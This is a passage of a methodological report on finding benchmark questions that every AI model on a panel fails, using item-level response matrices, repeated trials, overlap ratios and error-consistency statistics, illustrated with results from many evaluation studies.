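# Finding Categories of Benchmark Questions That All Models Fail by Comparing Their Answers Question by Question

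## What the comparison does and the terms it needs

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Developers and researchers use it to measure what an AI model can do, and usually report the share of questions the model got right. Question-by-question comparison uses the individual answers behind that score. A researcher compares several models' answers to the same questions, finds the questions that every model gets wrong every time, and checks whether those questions have something in common, such as requiring the model to read a value off a figure or compute a number precisely.

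The extra work is needed because two models can get nearly equal scores while missing quite different questions, and the scores alone don't show how much their mistakes overlap. In *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, Basdemirci and Tassoker (2026) gave three models 233 questions from the Turkish specialist exam, once each. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 8 and Gemini Pro 3 missed 9, but only 4 of the missed questions were the same. *Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China’s National Medical Licensing Examination* reports a larger overlap between two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On past questions from China's medical licensing exam, R1 missed 999 and V3 missed 1,014, and 715 of these, or about seven in ten, were the same.

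The idea predates today's chatbots. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) made the same point about image classifiers and human observers, and introduced error consistency, a measure of how far two systems' mistakes coincide beyond chance. The main obstacle now is that every benchmark run produces a record of each answer, but evaluators routinely discard it once they have the average. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should release these records in a standardized form.

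### Who needs to know which questions failed

Knowing which questions every model fails is useful to people who build benchmarks, among others. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 medical questions to twelve models. All twelve answered 1,448 of them correctly and all twelve missed 107. Neither group affects the ranking, because every model scores the same on it, so the differences between models come from the other 1,521 questions. The 107 do keep every score at least 3.5 points below 100%, and a builder would want to know whether the models missed them because the medicine is hard or because the answer key is wrong. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them. The check also works on a small scale. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, rechecked the questions that at most one model had answered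 correctly and found two wrong keys.

The comparison gives developers specific failures to work on. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) ran three models thirty times on each of 21 physics questions. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, scored 0% on one question about adding velocities, a failure that is not apparent from its 73% average. Gemini 3 Flash solved that question nearly every time, and about 84% of the students who took the test got it right, so the question is answerable and the trouble lies with GPT-5.2. If all three models had failed, a developer could not have reached that conclusion as quickly.

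Reading the failed answers can narrow the diagnosis further, from a general weakness in physics to a specific mistake. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) discusses a problem in which GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but each time added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves.

Some people ask several models the same question and trust the answer if the models agree. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) warns that models can agree because of a shared bias or a memorized shortcut, and found that confident errors recurred across providers more often than chance would produce. For example, in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, five of ten answers to a question about the smallest human chromosome were wrong, and all five named chromosome 22 instead of 21. Using more capable models may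 not solve this, because pairs of accurate models agree on wrong answers more than weaker pairs do, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

Voting among models has the same problem. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Part of that loss probably occurred because weak models can outvote strong ones even when their errors are unrelated. In the Turkish genetics study, where the three models were about equally good, a majority vote beat the best model by one question. But no way of counting the votes could have produced correct answers to the four questions that all three missed.

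### The terms

An *item* is one benchmark question together with its answer key. The definition includes the key because answers are marked wrong by comparing them with it, and some keys contain mistakes.

A *trial* is one independent attempt by one model at one item. A model can give different answers to the same question, so Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs several trials of each task in its evaluations.

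The *panel* is the set of models being compared, all given the same items. Leaving out even a middling model can change the results. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), ten models took the spatial-reasoning test, and only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ranked seventh in overall accuracy on that part of the test, solved a certain item about symmetry. Without that model on the panel, the item would have been recorded as one that every model failed.

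A *response matrix* has a row for each model (or for each trial, if the researcher keeps the trials separate) and a column for each item. Each cell records whether the model answered that item correctly.

With several trials, every item falls into one of three groups for a given model. It is *always-right* if the model succeeds in every trial, *always-wrong* if it fails in every trial, and *mixed* otherwise. *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese qualifying exam for laboratory technologists, shows why repeated trials are worth running. On one paper of 972 questions, 76 items were always-wrong for ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking, 52 were mixed and 844 were always-right. The model made 101, 103 and 98 errors in its three sessions, so roughly a quarter of the errors in each session were on items that it got right in another.

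A *universal failure* is an item that every model on the panel fails in every trial. The label means less in the many studies that run only one trial per model.

A *shared blind spot* is a kind of valid item that all models on the panel fail for a common reason. Identifying one is a much stronger claim than identifying a universal failure, which anyone can find in the response matrix, because it explains why the models fail. People easily confuse the two. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) gave 100 brainteasers to eight models and found three that no model solved in any run. (Tang describes ten runs per question, but the total of 300 responses per model implies three.) Tang calls these brainteasers "reasoning blind spots shared across architectures". They may be, but Tang did not test other causes, and all eight models came from two families, Claude and GPT. This report therefore classes them as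 universal failures and possible shared blind spots.

### Ten items, three models, three trials

Suppose models A, B and C each attempt ten items three times. Each cell gives the number of times a model succeeded on an item out of three attempts, so this is a compressed response matrix. The full matrix would have nine rows, one for each attempt by each model, with every item marked right or wrong.

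| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

A's always-wrong items are the zeros in its row, and the same goes for B and C:

- A: {8, 9}
- B: {7, 8, 9}
- C: {6, 8, 9, 10}

The universal failures are the items in the intersection of all three sets, {8, 9}. Item 7 is hard, with three successes in nine attempts, but it is not one of them because A solved it twice and C once. Item 10 is not one either because A always solves it, though B's single success would have been enough to exclude it.

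The totals on the right show none of this. If A had failed items 1 and 2 in every trial and always solved items 8 and 9, it would still score 23, and B and C would still score 19 and 16, but the panel would have no universal failures.

The table also shows why repeated trials help. If the study had kept only one of the three trials for each model, chosen at random, items 8 and 9 would still be universal failures. Item 7 would sometimes be one too. A fails it in one trial of three, B in all three, and C in two, so the probability that all three models fail it together is 1/3 × 1 × 2/3, or 2/9. In those cases, the list of universal failures would have three entries, including one that A usually gets right.

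### Five explanations for a universal failure

Every model failed items 8 and 9 in all nine trials. One possible explanation among several is a *shared blind spot*, meaning a common cause for the models' failures. In *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions*, Kitano, Masaki and colleagues (2026) found that all four of their models missed 15 of 209 questions. Many of the 15 depended on Japanese guidelines or patient statistics. One concerned the risk tiers in Japan's 2019 hypertension guidelines. The models counted obesity as a major risk factor, in line with international standards, but the Japanese tiers leave it out. These failures seem to have a common cause, although Kitano and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis.

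The same study also suggests a second possibility, *ordinary difficulty*. The panel had two newer reasoning models and two older ones. Both newer models succeeded and both older ones failed on 25 questions, and the reverse never happened. Questions that differ only in difficulty would produce much the same pattern, and the whole panel would fail the hardest of them without sharing any special weakness. Ordinary difficulty may fully explain some of the 15.

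The item may also be *defective*, with a wrong answer key, missing material, corrupted text or more than one defensible answer. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) gives the example of a puzzle that asks about spotted puppies. The English version says that each of Ibrahim's dogs has 13 puppies with spots, but the Bengali version doesn't mention that these puppies have spots. All twelve models scored 0% on the Bengali version, which could be mistaken for evidence that they are bad at Bengali.

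A *scoring fault* occurs later, at grading, when a model's answer gets a lower score than it deserves, for example because a program could not read a correct answer in an unexpected format. A strict rule can have a similar effect without being a mistake. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, all four models got a failing grade on the same 11 of 67 cases in one part of the test. The researchers attribute this to their own scoring rules, which cap the grade at D if an answer misstates one hearing value, however good the rest of it is. The models did misstate values, which is a real weakness, but the rule gave failing grades to answers that were only partly wrong.

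That leaves *chance*, which matters most when trials are few. On a question about liquid on a slope, Tufino and colleagues recorded success rates of 57%, 33% and 3% for their three models. With one trial per model instead of thirty, the probability of three wrong answers would have been about 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.97, or 28%, and the item could easily have been reported as a universal failure, even though one model answered it correctly in more than half of its trials. The paper's abstract says that all three models fail completely on a few items, but the item-level results show that Gemini 3 Flash never had a success rate below 50% on any of them.

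A short list of items that every model fails can include several of these causes. All 15 models failed five of the 305 Colombian law items, and Manrique and colleagues give the likely cause of each. Two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, and the models tended to choose something more concrete. One asked about a resolution whose text the models had not received. The researchers classed another as ambiguous, and the last depended on a point that legal scholars dispute. Only the first two look at all like a shared blind spot, and two items are very few to base a category on.

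The later steps of the work separate these explanations, and their order matters. Among the 107 medical questions that all twelve models missed, Nananukul and Kejriwal noticed a recurring group whose answer options contained typing errors. Someone who sorted the failures into categories before checking the items could end up announcing a weakness that belongs to the typist. The work therefore runs as follows:

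1. Collect the answers, with the same items and the same format for every model, over several trials.
2. Measure how far the models' failures overlap, and compare that with the overlap that chance alone would give.
3. Allow for ordinary difficulty.
4. Remove defective items and correct scoring faults.
5. Sort the remaining failures into categories.
6. Test whether a category is more common among the universal failures than in the benchmark as a whole.
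7. Change the items, for instance by replacing a figure with the values it shows, and see whether the failures go away.

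## Collecting the answers: models, trials, format and scoring

Much of a response matrix depends on how researchers collect the answers, as well as on what the models can do. More trials, a stronger model, a different answer format or a higher length limit can each shorten the list of universal failures, even when the items stay the same. It is best to settle these choices before the first run, because researchers who have seen the list may be tempted to base the choices on how they change it.

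### How many trials

Suppose a model has the same probability p of answering an item correctly on every trial, and the trials are independent. The model then fails all k trials with probability (1 − p)^k. If it solves an item one time in five (p = 0.2), it fails all three of three trials with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. An item that the model can sometimes solve is therefore slightly more likely than not to look always-wrong after three trials.

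If a model fails all k trials of a question, the usual upper bound on its success probability p is the largest value that would produce k failures in a row at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^k = 0.05 gives this 95% one-sided bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Trials, all failed | Chance of this if p = 0.2 | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 51% | 63% |
| 5 | 33% | 45% |
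| 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 20 | 1% | 14% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 10% |

A model that fails an item in three out of three trials could still have a success rate above 50% on it. When a model fails all k trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is close to 3/k for larger k, so halving the bound takes about twice as many trials.

That bound is a worst case for one item considered alone, and the other items usually give some reason to expect a lower p. In the Chinese laboratory exam study, Niu and colleagues asked each of two models about 3,900 questions in three sittings, at least a day apart and each in a fresh conversation. DeepSeek-R1 missed 392 questions at least once: 220 in all three sittings, 82 in two and 90 in one. ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking missed 590: 328 in all three sittings, 113 in two and 149 in one. For both models, about 72% of wrong answers came from questions the model missed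 in all three sittings.

Coin-flipping would not produce those counts. At p = 0.5, questions missed once and questions missed twice would each be three times as common as questions missed three times. Niu and colleagues conclude that the models have stable gaps in their knowledge, which is probably right for a good part of the 220 questions but not necessarily for all of them. As a rough check, suppose that the questions DeepSeek-R1 sometimes solves have success chances spread evenly between 0 and 1. Such questions would show no, one, two or three errors equally often, so the 82 and the 90 imply that roughly 86 of the 220 are also questions the model sometimes solves. On that assumption, it practically never solves the other 130 or so. A different assumption would change the split, but the model can almost certainly solve some of the 220 some of the time.

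Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports many more trials. The research organization made 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 problems from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. A single run left 205 problems unsolved on average, four runs together left 176, eight left 167 and all 32 left 156. So about a quarter of the problems that GPT-5 missed in a typical run were ones it solved in another run. More than half of the decrease in unsolved problems came within the first four runs.

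Epoch AI then randomly chose ten of the remaining problems that no other model had solved either, and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none. After 132 failures the upper bound on p is 2.2%, which is low but, as Epoch AI points out, not zero. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, p is 1 in 1,024, and the model would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. Errors in the benchmark may also have made it impossible for a right answer to be marked correct on some of the ten. The corrected FrontierMath that Epoch AI released in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

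A model that fails an item on every trial may be failing only under the conditions tested. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers*, ran two models three times each, a week apart. DeepSeek-R1 failed a question about the volume of fluid for flushing in a dose of epinephrine in all three English runs, but answered it correctly in all three Chinese runs. The English runs alone would have given the wrong impression that the model could not answer the question.

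Xu and colleagues counted a question as correct if at least two of its three runs were correct. This avoids counting three related answers as three separate questions, but it also gives a question answered correctly once the same score as one never answered correctly. Finding questions that all models fail requires telling these two cases apart, so the matrix should keep the result of every trial.

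Repeated trials also need ordinary sampling, with a separate random seed for each, so that their answers can differ. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At zero, the model takes its most probable next word every time, so three trials would mostly produce the same answer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) collected one response per item at zero temperature from up to 192 models, which suits a study with many models and no repeats.

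Epoch AI's follow-up suggests an efficient way to get more trials, by repeating only the items that every model failed. Four models attempting 1,000 items three times produce 12,000 answers. If all four fail 40 of those items in every trial, twenty more trials of those 40 require 3,200 answers, fewer than the 4,000 needed for a fourth trial of the whole benchmark. The new trials are also fairer evidence, because the 40 items were selected for their failures in the first three trials, and some of those failures may have been bad luck.

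### Which models go on the panel

Adding a model can shrink the set of universal failures but never enlarge it, because an item leaves the set if any model solves it even once. The same is true of adding trials. Two studies of the same benchmark can therefore report very different numbers of universal failures only because they tested different models.

Adding a single strong model to the panel can eliminate nearly all the universal failures. FrontierMath's hardest tier had 48 private problems in its first version. When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, all runs of all models together had solved 20 of them, which left 28 universal failures, a reasonable number to sort into categories. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* then reported that the model scored 97.6% on the corrected version, which works out to 40 of 41 problems. The corrections explain part of the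 change, since Epoch AI removed seven problems from the tier and repaired twelve. But the best Claude models in the same comparison scored 87.8%, or 36 of 41, so a panel could have had as many as five universal failures without GPT-6 Astra and has at most one with it.

GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, so a panel that includes it can have at most about eight universal failures. Leaving it out gives a researcher more items to study, but those items then reveal weaknesses only in the weaker models. Using a harder benchmark is usually better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, the best score in OpenAI's table is 65.0%, even with tools.

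Weak models rarely remove anything from the list (the symmetry item in *Geometric Parrots* was an exception), but they can make the result sound stronger than it is. "All twelve models failed" is more impressive than "all three good models failed", but it means about the same if the other nine fail most hard items anyway.

Near-duplicates also inflate the count. AIMS's *SuperGPQA*, a page from a Stanford group that collects evaluation data, has results for 49 models on 26,529 graduate-level questions. Three of the 49 are OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, scoring 48%, 53% and 55%. Another three are GPT-4o releases from different dates in 2024. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, also lists a current model, GPT-6 Astra, at two settings, with scores of 96.3% and 96.1% on GPQA Diamond. Similar scores don't prove similar mistakes, but versions of one model share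 most of their training, so a second version's failure on the same question is closer to a repeat trial than to a result from an independent model.

In Epoch AI's FrontierMath runs, a familiar kind of model added little to the set of solved problems. Across all models and runs, 165 of the 290 problems were solved at least once. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved by at least two groups. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that nothing else had solved, while 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 such problems.

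A reasonable panel has one strong model from each of several developers. If the data include several versions of a model, the researcher can merge them into one row that counts an item as solved if any version solved it. The write-up should give the number of developers as well as the number of rows.

### Reasoning settings, tools and images

Each row of the matrix is a model with particular settings, and the settings can matter as much as the model. For instance, GPT-5.2's complete failure on the velocity question occurred with its reasoning mode off. Settings can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Epoch AI meant to run GPT-5 at high reasoning effort in its 32 runs, but a bug caused it to run at medium.

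Published scores are a poor guide here because developers often report results from the most favourable setting. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any reasoning effort, and notes that its results may differ slightly from those of ChatGPT, which uses different instructions and tools. Comparing models question by question requires one setting per model, fixed beforehand and recorded with every answer.

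The software around the model also affects the results. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, Buntz (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. Failing a game with the standard software would therefore reflect the software more than the model. AIMS's *Data*, a textbook chapter, accordingly treats the model and its surrounding software together as the thing being tested whenever the model works as an agent.

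Whether to allow tools depends on what the trial is meant to test. If models are suspected of being unable to compute a number precisely, a trial without a calculator tests their arithmetic, while a trial with one tests whether they can set up the calculation. Both are worth testing, but separately, because a panel that mixes the two conditions measures neither ability. Web search needs more caution because a model may find a public benchmark's answer key.

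Technical errors are easiest to mistake for discoveries when questions include images. If the software drops the figures before the questions reach the models, every model will fail every question that depends on a figure, and those questions will look like a real category of shared failure. Asking each model to describe some of the images takes a few minutes and confirms that they arrived.

Many studies avoid this problem by leaving out questions that rely on figures. Niu and colleagues dropped 91 because their copies were too blurred to read, and Xu and colleagues dropped theirs as well. These exclusions were reasonable, but they meant that neither study could find a weakness in reading figures, which is one of the likelier places to find one. Epoch AI judges in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that visual and spatial reasoning still lags behind reasoning over text.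 In one informal test, its staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The top models scored around 40%.

### Multiple choice or open answers

A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice item will still be right some of the time. With four options, each guess is wrong with probability 0.75. If four models each run three trials, all twelve answers are wrong with probability 0.75^12, or about 3%. So if every model were guessing on 100 items, only about three of those items would be counted as universal failures.

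When every model fails a multiple-choice question, something has usually drawn them to a wrong option, or *distractor*. The distractor may reflect a common misconception, give a number that results from a typical slip, or sound more specific than the right answer. The answer key may also be mistaken, and the "wrong" option correct. Models that failed a Colombian law question usually chose the same distractor, whereas random guesses would have been spread across the options.

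The search misses topics that no model on the panel knows anything about. Items on such a topic will each have about three correct answers in twelve, scattered among models and trials, so the list will include none of them. To find these topics, a researcher has to look separately for items on which the panel's accuracy is close to chance.

The 3% assumes four options per question. SuperGPQA averages 9.67, and with that many, twelve guesses all miss about 27% of the time. The 3% also assumes that the twelve guesses are independent, which is optimistic. A model that can't solve the question may pick the same letter in every trial. Four models then make only four independent guesses, which all miss with probability 0.75^4, or 32%. Rotating the order of the options between trials reduces this problem.

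Open answers have almost none of this problem. FrontierMath's answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so the chance of guessing one is practically zero. Epoch AI notes that one success in 32 runs shows that a problem is within a model's reach only because guessing is so unlikely to work. On a four-option item, 32 guesses would nearly always include the right letter. But a model that doesn't know the answer to an open item will fail it every time, so the open items that all models fail are a more mixed group, including some that test obscure facts and others that expose real errors of reasoning. Because the two formats select different kinds of failure, a benchmark that has both should get a separate list for each.

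Open answers are harder to mark. Xu and colleagues had two neonatologists mark theirs and counted incomplete answers as incorrect. The two disagreed on 6 of 402 answers. For numerical answers, someone has to decide how large an error to accept.

### Answers that are missing rather than wrong

A zero in the matrix can mean that the model gave a wrong answer, ran out of tokens, declined to answer or gave an answer that the marking program couldn't read. Many benchmarks score these cases the same way. FrontierMath, for example, gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one.

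Truncation, where the model reaches its limit on tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) before it finishes, is the most misleading of these because it affects the items that need long workings. A low limit can therefore produce a group of universal failures that all involve lengthy calculation and look just like a weakness in calculating. Under a limit of 100,000 tokens, GPT-5 ran over on 3% of FrontierMath problems and scored 25%. When Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold, the model never ran over and scored 29%, though some of that gain may be ordinary variation between runs. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which may be enough for testing whether a model refuses a harmful request but would be far too low for a mathematics benchmark.

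Refusals also cluster by subject, for instance when a safety filter blocks questions about toxins or viruses. Some evaluators replace a refusal with another model's answer. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a question on a health benchmark, OpenAI used an answer from Claude Opus 5. This is a sensible way to score a product, but it puts two models' answers into one row of a response matrix.

Strict formats lead to unreadable answers. The prompt in Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a UK government collection of benchmark code, instructs the model to respond with only the word ANSWER, a colon and a letter. A model that reasons to the right option but words its last line differently may score zero, depending on which variations the scoring program accepts.

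It helps to record a code for each answer, such as right, wrong, cut off, refused, unreadable or no reply, and to convert the codes to ones and zeros only at the end. An item then counts as a universal failure only if every trial produced an answer coded as wrong. If any answer to an item is cut off, the whole panel of models answers that item again with a higher output limit. Refusals are listed separately because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

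The full text of every answer is also worth keeping. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two of the hardest FrontierMath problems, according to the change log of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One fault was in the marking program, so Epoch AI could re-mark the stored answers, and it found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had been right. The other fault was in the problem itself, so Epoch AI had to rerun every model that had scored over 10%.

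A fault in collecting or marking answers can give a model a zero on every question. Such a row of zeros would stand out in most analyses, but it is easy to miss in a search for universal failures because it never removes a question from the list. AIMS's page *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 19 systems, and two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a DeepSeek model, score exactly 0, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 16.5%. These zeros may be genuine, but a fault seems at least as likely, in which case the panel is effectively two models smaller than it looks.

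### Answers that other people have collected

Running a panel costs money, but several groups have published item-level answers that anyone can use. OpenEval, the archive that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. It stores the original item separately from the prompt the model received, and keeps the model's settings with each response. Each of its datasets covers between 11 and 252 models. WILD, a dataset from Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), has answers from 65 models on 109,564 items. The largest of these collections is AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, with 92.1 million responses to 8.4 million items from 270 benchmarks.

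The totals overstate how useful the data is. The Stanford data bank averages about eleven responses per item, but they are spread very unevenly. One dataset has over 1.1 million questions, all answered by a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, and nobody has graded the answers. Benchmarks that many models have answered are better suited to this work. A few of them use images, such as MathVista, which has 1,000 math questions with pictures and answers from 263 systems.

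Few datasets include repeated trials. SuperGPQA and the GPQA report in Inspect Evals each have one verdict per model and question. One exception is AIMS's *Large Language Monkeys*, which keeps every sample from a study of repeated attempts, covering 525 items and 13 systems. Another is MathArena, which gave each of six models four attempts at the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, according to the University of Tartu course notebook *IRT modeling*. Six problems are far too few to form a category. AIMS's *MathArena Platform* holds the results from that contest and others, with the full conversations.

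Gaps in the matrix mean that a solve rate of 0% can rest on very few answers. The Humanity's Last Exam data cover 1,792 of the 2,500 questions, and only 39% of the cells have a result, or about seven systems per question. The top row is an ensemble that combines several models' answers, not a separate model. Gaps are also rarely random. In the data for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that keeps adding problems, older models attempted only the earlier problems, according to AIMS. The newest problems therefore have fewer attempts, all by newer models.

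Some answer matrices have had the universal failures removed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* removed every item on which all models had the same result, because such items can't help tell models apart. This was correct for that study's purpose, but anyone who reuses a matrix cleaned this way will find no universal failures and might think there never were any.

Question text can be missing too. The owners of Humanity's Last Exam restrict access to its questions, so the Stanford page shows the correct answers and the models' responses but not the questions. Sorting those failures by content requires access to the original benchmark. Other benchmarks have public questions but no record of how each model answered them.

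Finally, the models in these public matrices are old. Of the systems in the Stanford data bank with a known release date, 274 date from 2024 and only 68 from 2026. The best model in the SuperGPQA data is DeepSeek-R1, at 62%. The *MMLU* data in AIMS covers 150 models from a retired leaderboard, which scored the probability a model gave to each option instead of asking it to write an answer. Public matrices like these are most useful for choosing candidate items. A researcher can take the items that every model in an old panel failed, which may be a few hundred out of many thousands, and run repeated trials of them on current models. This misses any item that an older model solved but every current model fails, so the same run should include a random sample of the remaining items.

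## Measuring how far the failures overlap

The researcher can use the response matrix to measure how often the models fail on the same items. The measures below use a single right-or-wrong result for each model on each item. If a study ran several trials, a model should count as failing an item only if the item is always-wrong for that model. In this section, a model's error rate is therefore its share of always-wrong items, or its ordinary error rate if the study ran only one trial.

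### The count and the overlap ratio

The simplest measure is the number of questions that every model missed. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a multilingual test of web-browsing agents, reports that five models with built-in search all missed 244 of its 423 questions, or 58%. This count measures how much of the benchmark is still beyond all five models, but judging whether they tend to fail together also requires each model's error rate. If each model missed only those 244 questions, their failures would coincide completely. If each missed a random 90% of the questions, all five would miss about 250 of the same ones (0.9^5 × 423) by chance alone.

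The *overlap ratio* is the number of shared failures divided by the number of items that at least one model failed. Suppose models A and B each miss 20 of 100 items, including 12 that both miss. At least one model missed 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 items, so the overlap ratio is 12/28, or 43%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the same measure for pairs of models and calls it joint failure, defined as the probability that both are wrong given that at least one is.

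Some studies instead report the share of one model's failures that another model repeats. For A and B, that is 12 of 20, or 60%. This share is always at least as high as the overlap ratio. On the Chinese medical licensing questions, for instance, each DeepSeek model shared about seven in ten of its failures with the other, but the overlap ratio is 715 of 1,298, or 55%.

The overlap ratio ignores items that every model solved, so adding easy questions to a benchmark doesn't change the ratio. But the ratio expected by chance depends on the models' error rates. If two models each miss a share p of the items and their errors are independent, their overlap ratio will be about p/(2 − p). That is 11% if they each miss 20% of the items, but 67% if they each miss 80%, so a large ratio on a very hard benchmark may be due to chance alone.

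Unequal error rates distort the ratio in the other direction. If one model misses 10 items and another misses 50, the ratio is only 20% even when the 50 include all 10. Adding models to the panel also tends to lower the ratio, because a new model can fail items the others passed and pass items they all failed.

### Error consistency

Error consistency corrects for chance. It is Cohen's kappa computed on whether two models are right or wrong on each item. For A and B, the results look like this:

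| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| A wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two models have the same result on 72 + 12 = 84 items, so their observed agreement is 0.84. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of items and both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for an expected agreement of 0.68. Kappa is the excess agreement divided by the largest excess possible:

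κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 0 means that the errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and a negative value means that they overlap less. If two models are equally accurate, a positive kappa is the probability with which one would have to copy the other's results, while otherwise answering independently, to produce the observed overlap (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*). For example, A and B fail together as often as they would if B copied A's result, right or wrong, on half the items.

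Kappa dates from 1960, and researchers in psychology and medicine use it to measure how well two people agree when they rate the same cases. *Beyond Accuracy*, the 2020 paper on image classifiers, applied it to errors. This followed an older proposal that theories of perception should predict responses to individual stimuli as well as averages. The paper's neural networks agreed with one another more than people did about which images were hard. Agreement between networks and people was close to zero in two of three experiments. The paper also simulated 100,000 experiments with unrelated observers to measure how far kappa differs from zero by chance. For two models that each miss 20 of 100 items, chance produces values between roughly −0.2 and 0.2, so the 0.5 for A and B is well outside that range.

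Even two runs of the same model will not reach a kappa of 1. ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking took the 972-question laboratory exam three times, and the numbers of questions it got wrong every time and only some of the time imply an average kappa of 0.81 between two sessions. If a different model had a kappa of 0.8 with ChatGPT on single runs of that exam, their failures would overlap about as much as possible.

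### Unequal accuracies and small samples

Kappa can reach 1 only when the two models have the same accuracy. Suppose a strong model misses 5 of 100 items and a weak one misses 40, including all 5 that the strong model misses. They are both wrong on 5 items and both right on 60, so the observed agreement is 0.65. The agreement expected by chance is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.59, and kappa is 0.06/0.41, or 0.15. This is close to the 0 expected if the models' errors were independent, even though the overlap is as large as the two error rates allow.

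Klein and colleagues point out that a model with no errors has a kappa of zero with every imperfect model. For two perfect models, kappa is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Among imperfect models, low kappas between the strongest and the weakest may reflect only the difference in their scores, so the fairest comparisons are between models of similar accuracy.

Kappa is also unstable when there are few items. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping to find out how unstable. The researcher draws items at random from the response matrix, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, then recomputes kappa, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the kappa values form a confidence interval. Each draw takes a whole item, with both models' results attached, because drawing each model's results separately would destroy the overlap.

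In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. For A and B, with only 100 items, a standard formula gives an interval from about 0.29 to 0.71, which excludes chance but includes anything from modest to very strong overlap. Klein and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 items, with accuracies around 75% and no higher than 90%. When they put intervals around an earlier ranking of 52 image models by similarity to people, every model's interval overlapped its neighbour's.

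Kappa estimates are less reliable when models are highly accurate because they then depend on very few errors. In the Turkish genetics study, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3 made 8 and 9 errors and shared 4, for a kappa of 0.45. Sharing 3 would have given 0.33, and sharing 5 would have given 0.57. Many current models score above 90% on popular benchmarks, so a harder benchmark will often improve the estimate more than a longer one.

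### What two models' shared errors consist of

A simple identity splits the errors that two models share into a part due to their error rates and a part due to correlation. Write 1 for each item that a model gets wrong and 0 for each that it gets right. If p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their two lists of ones and zeros, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

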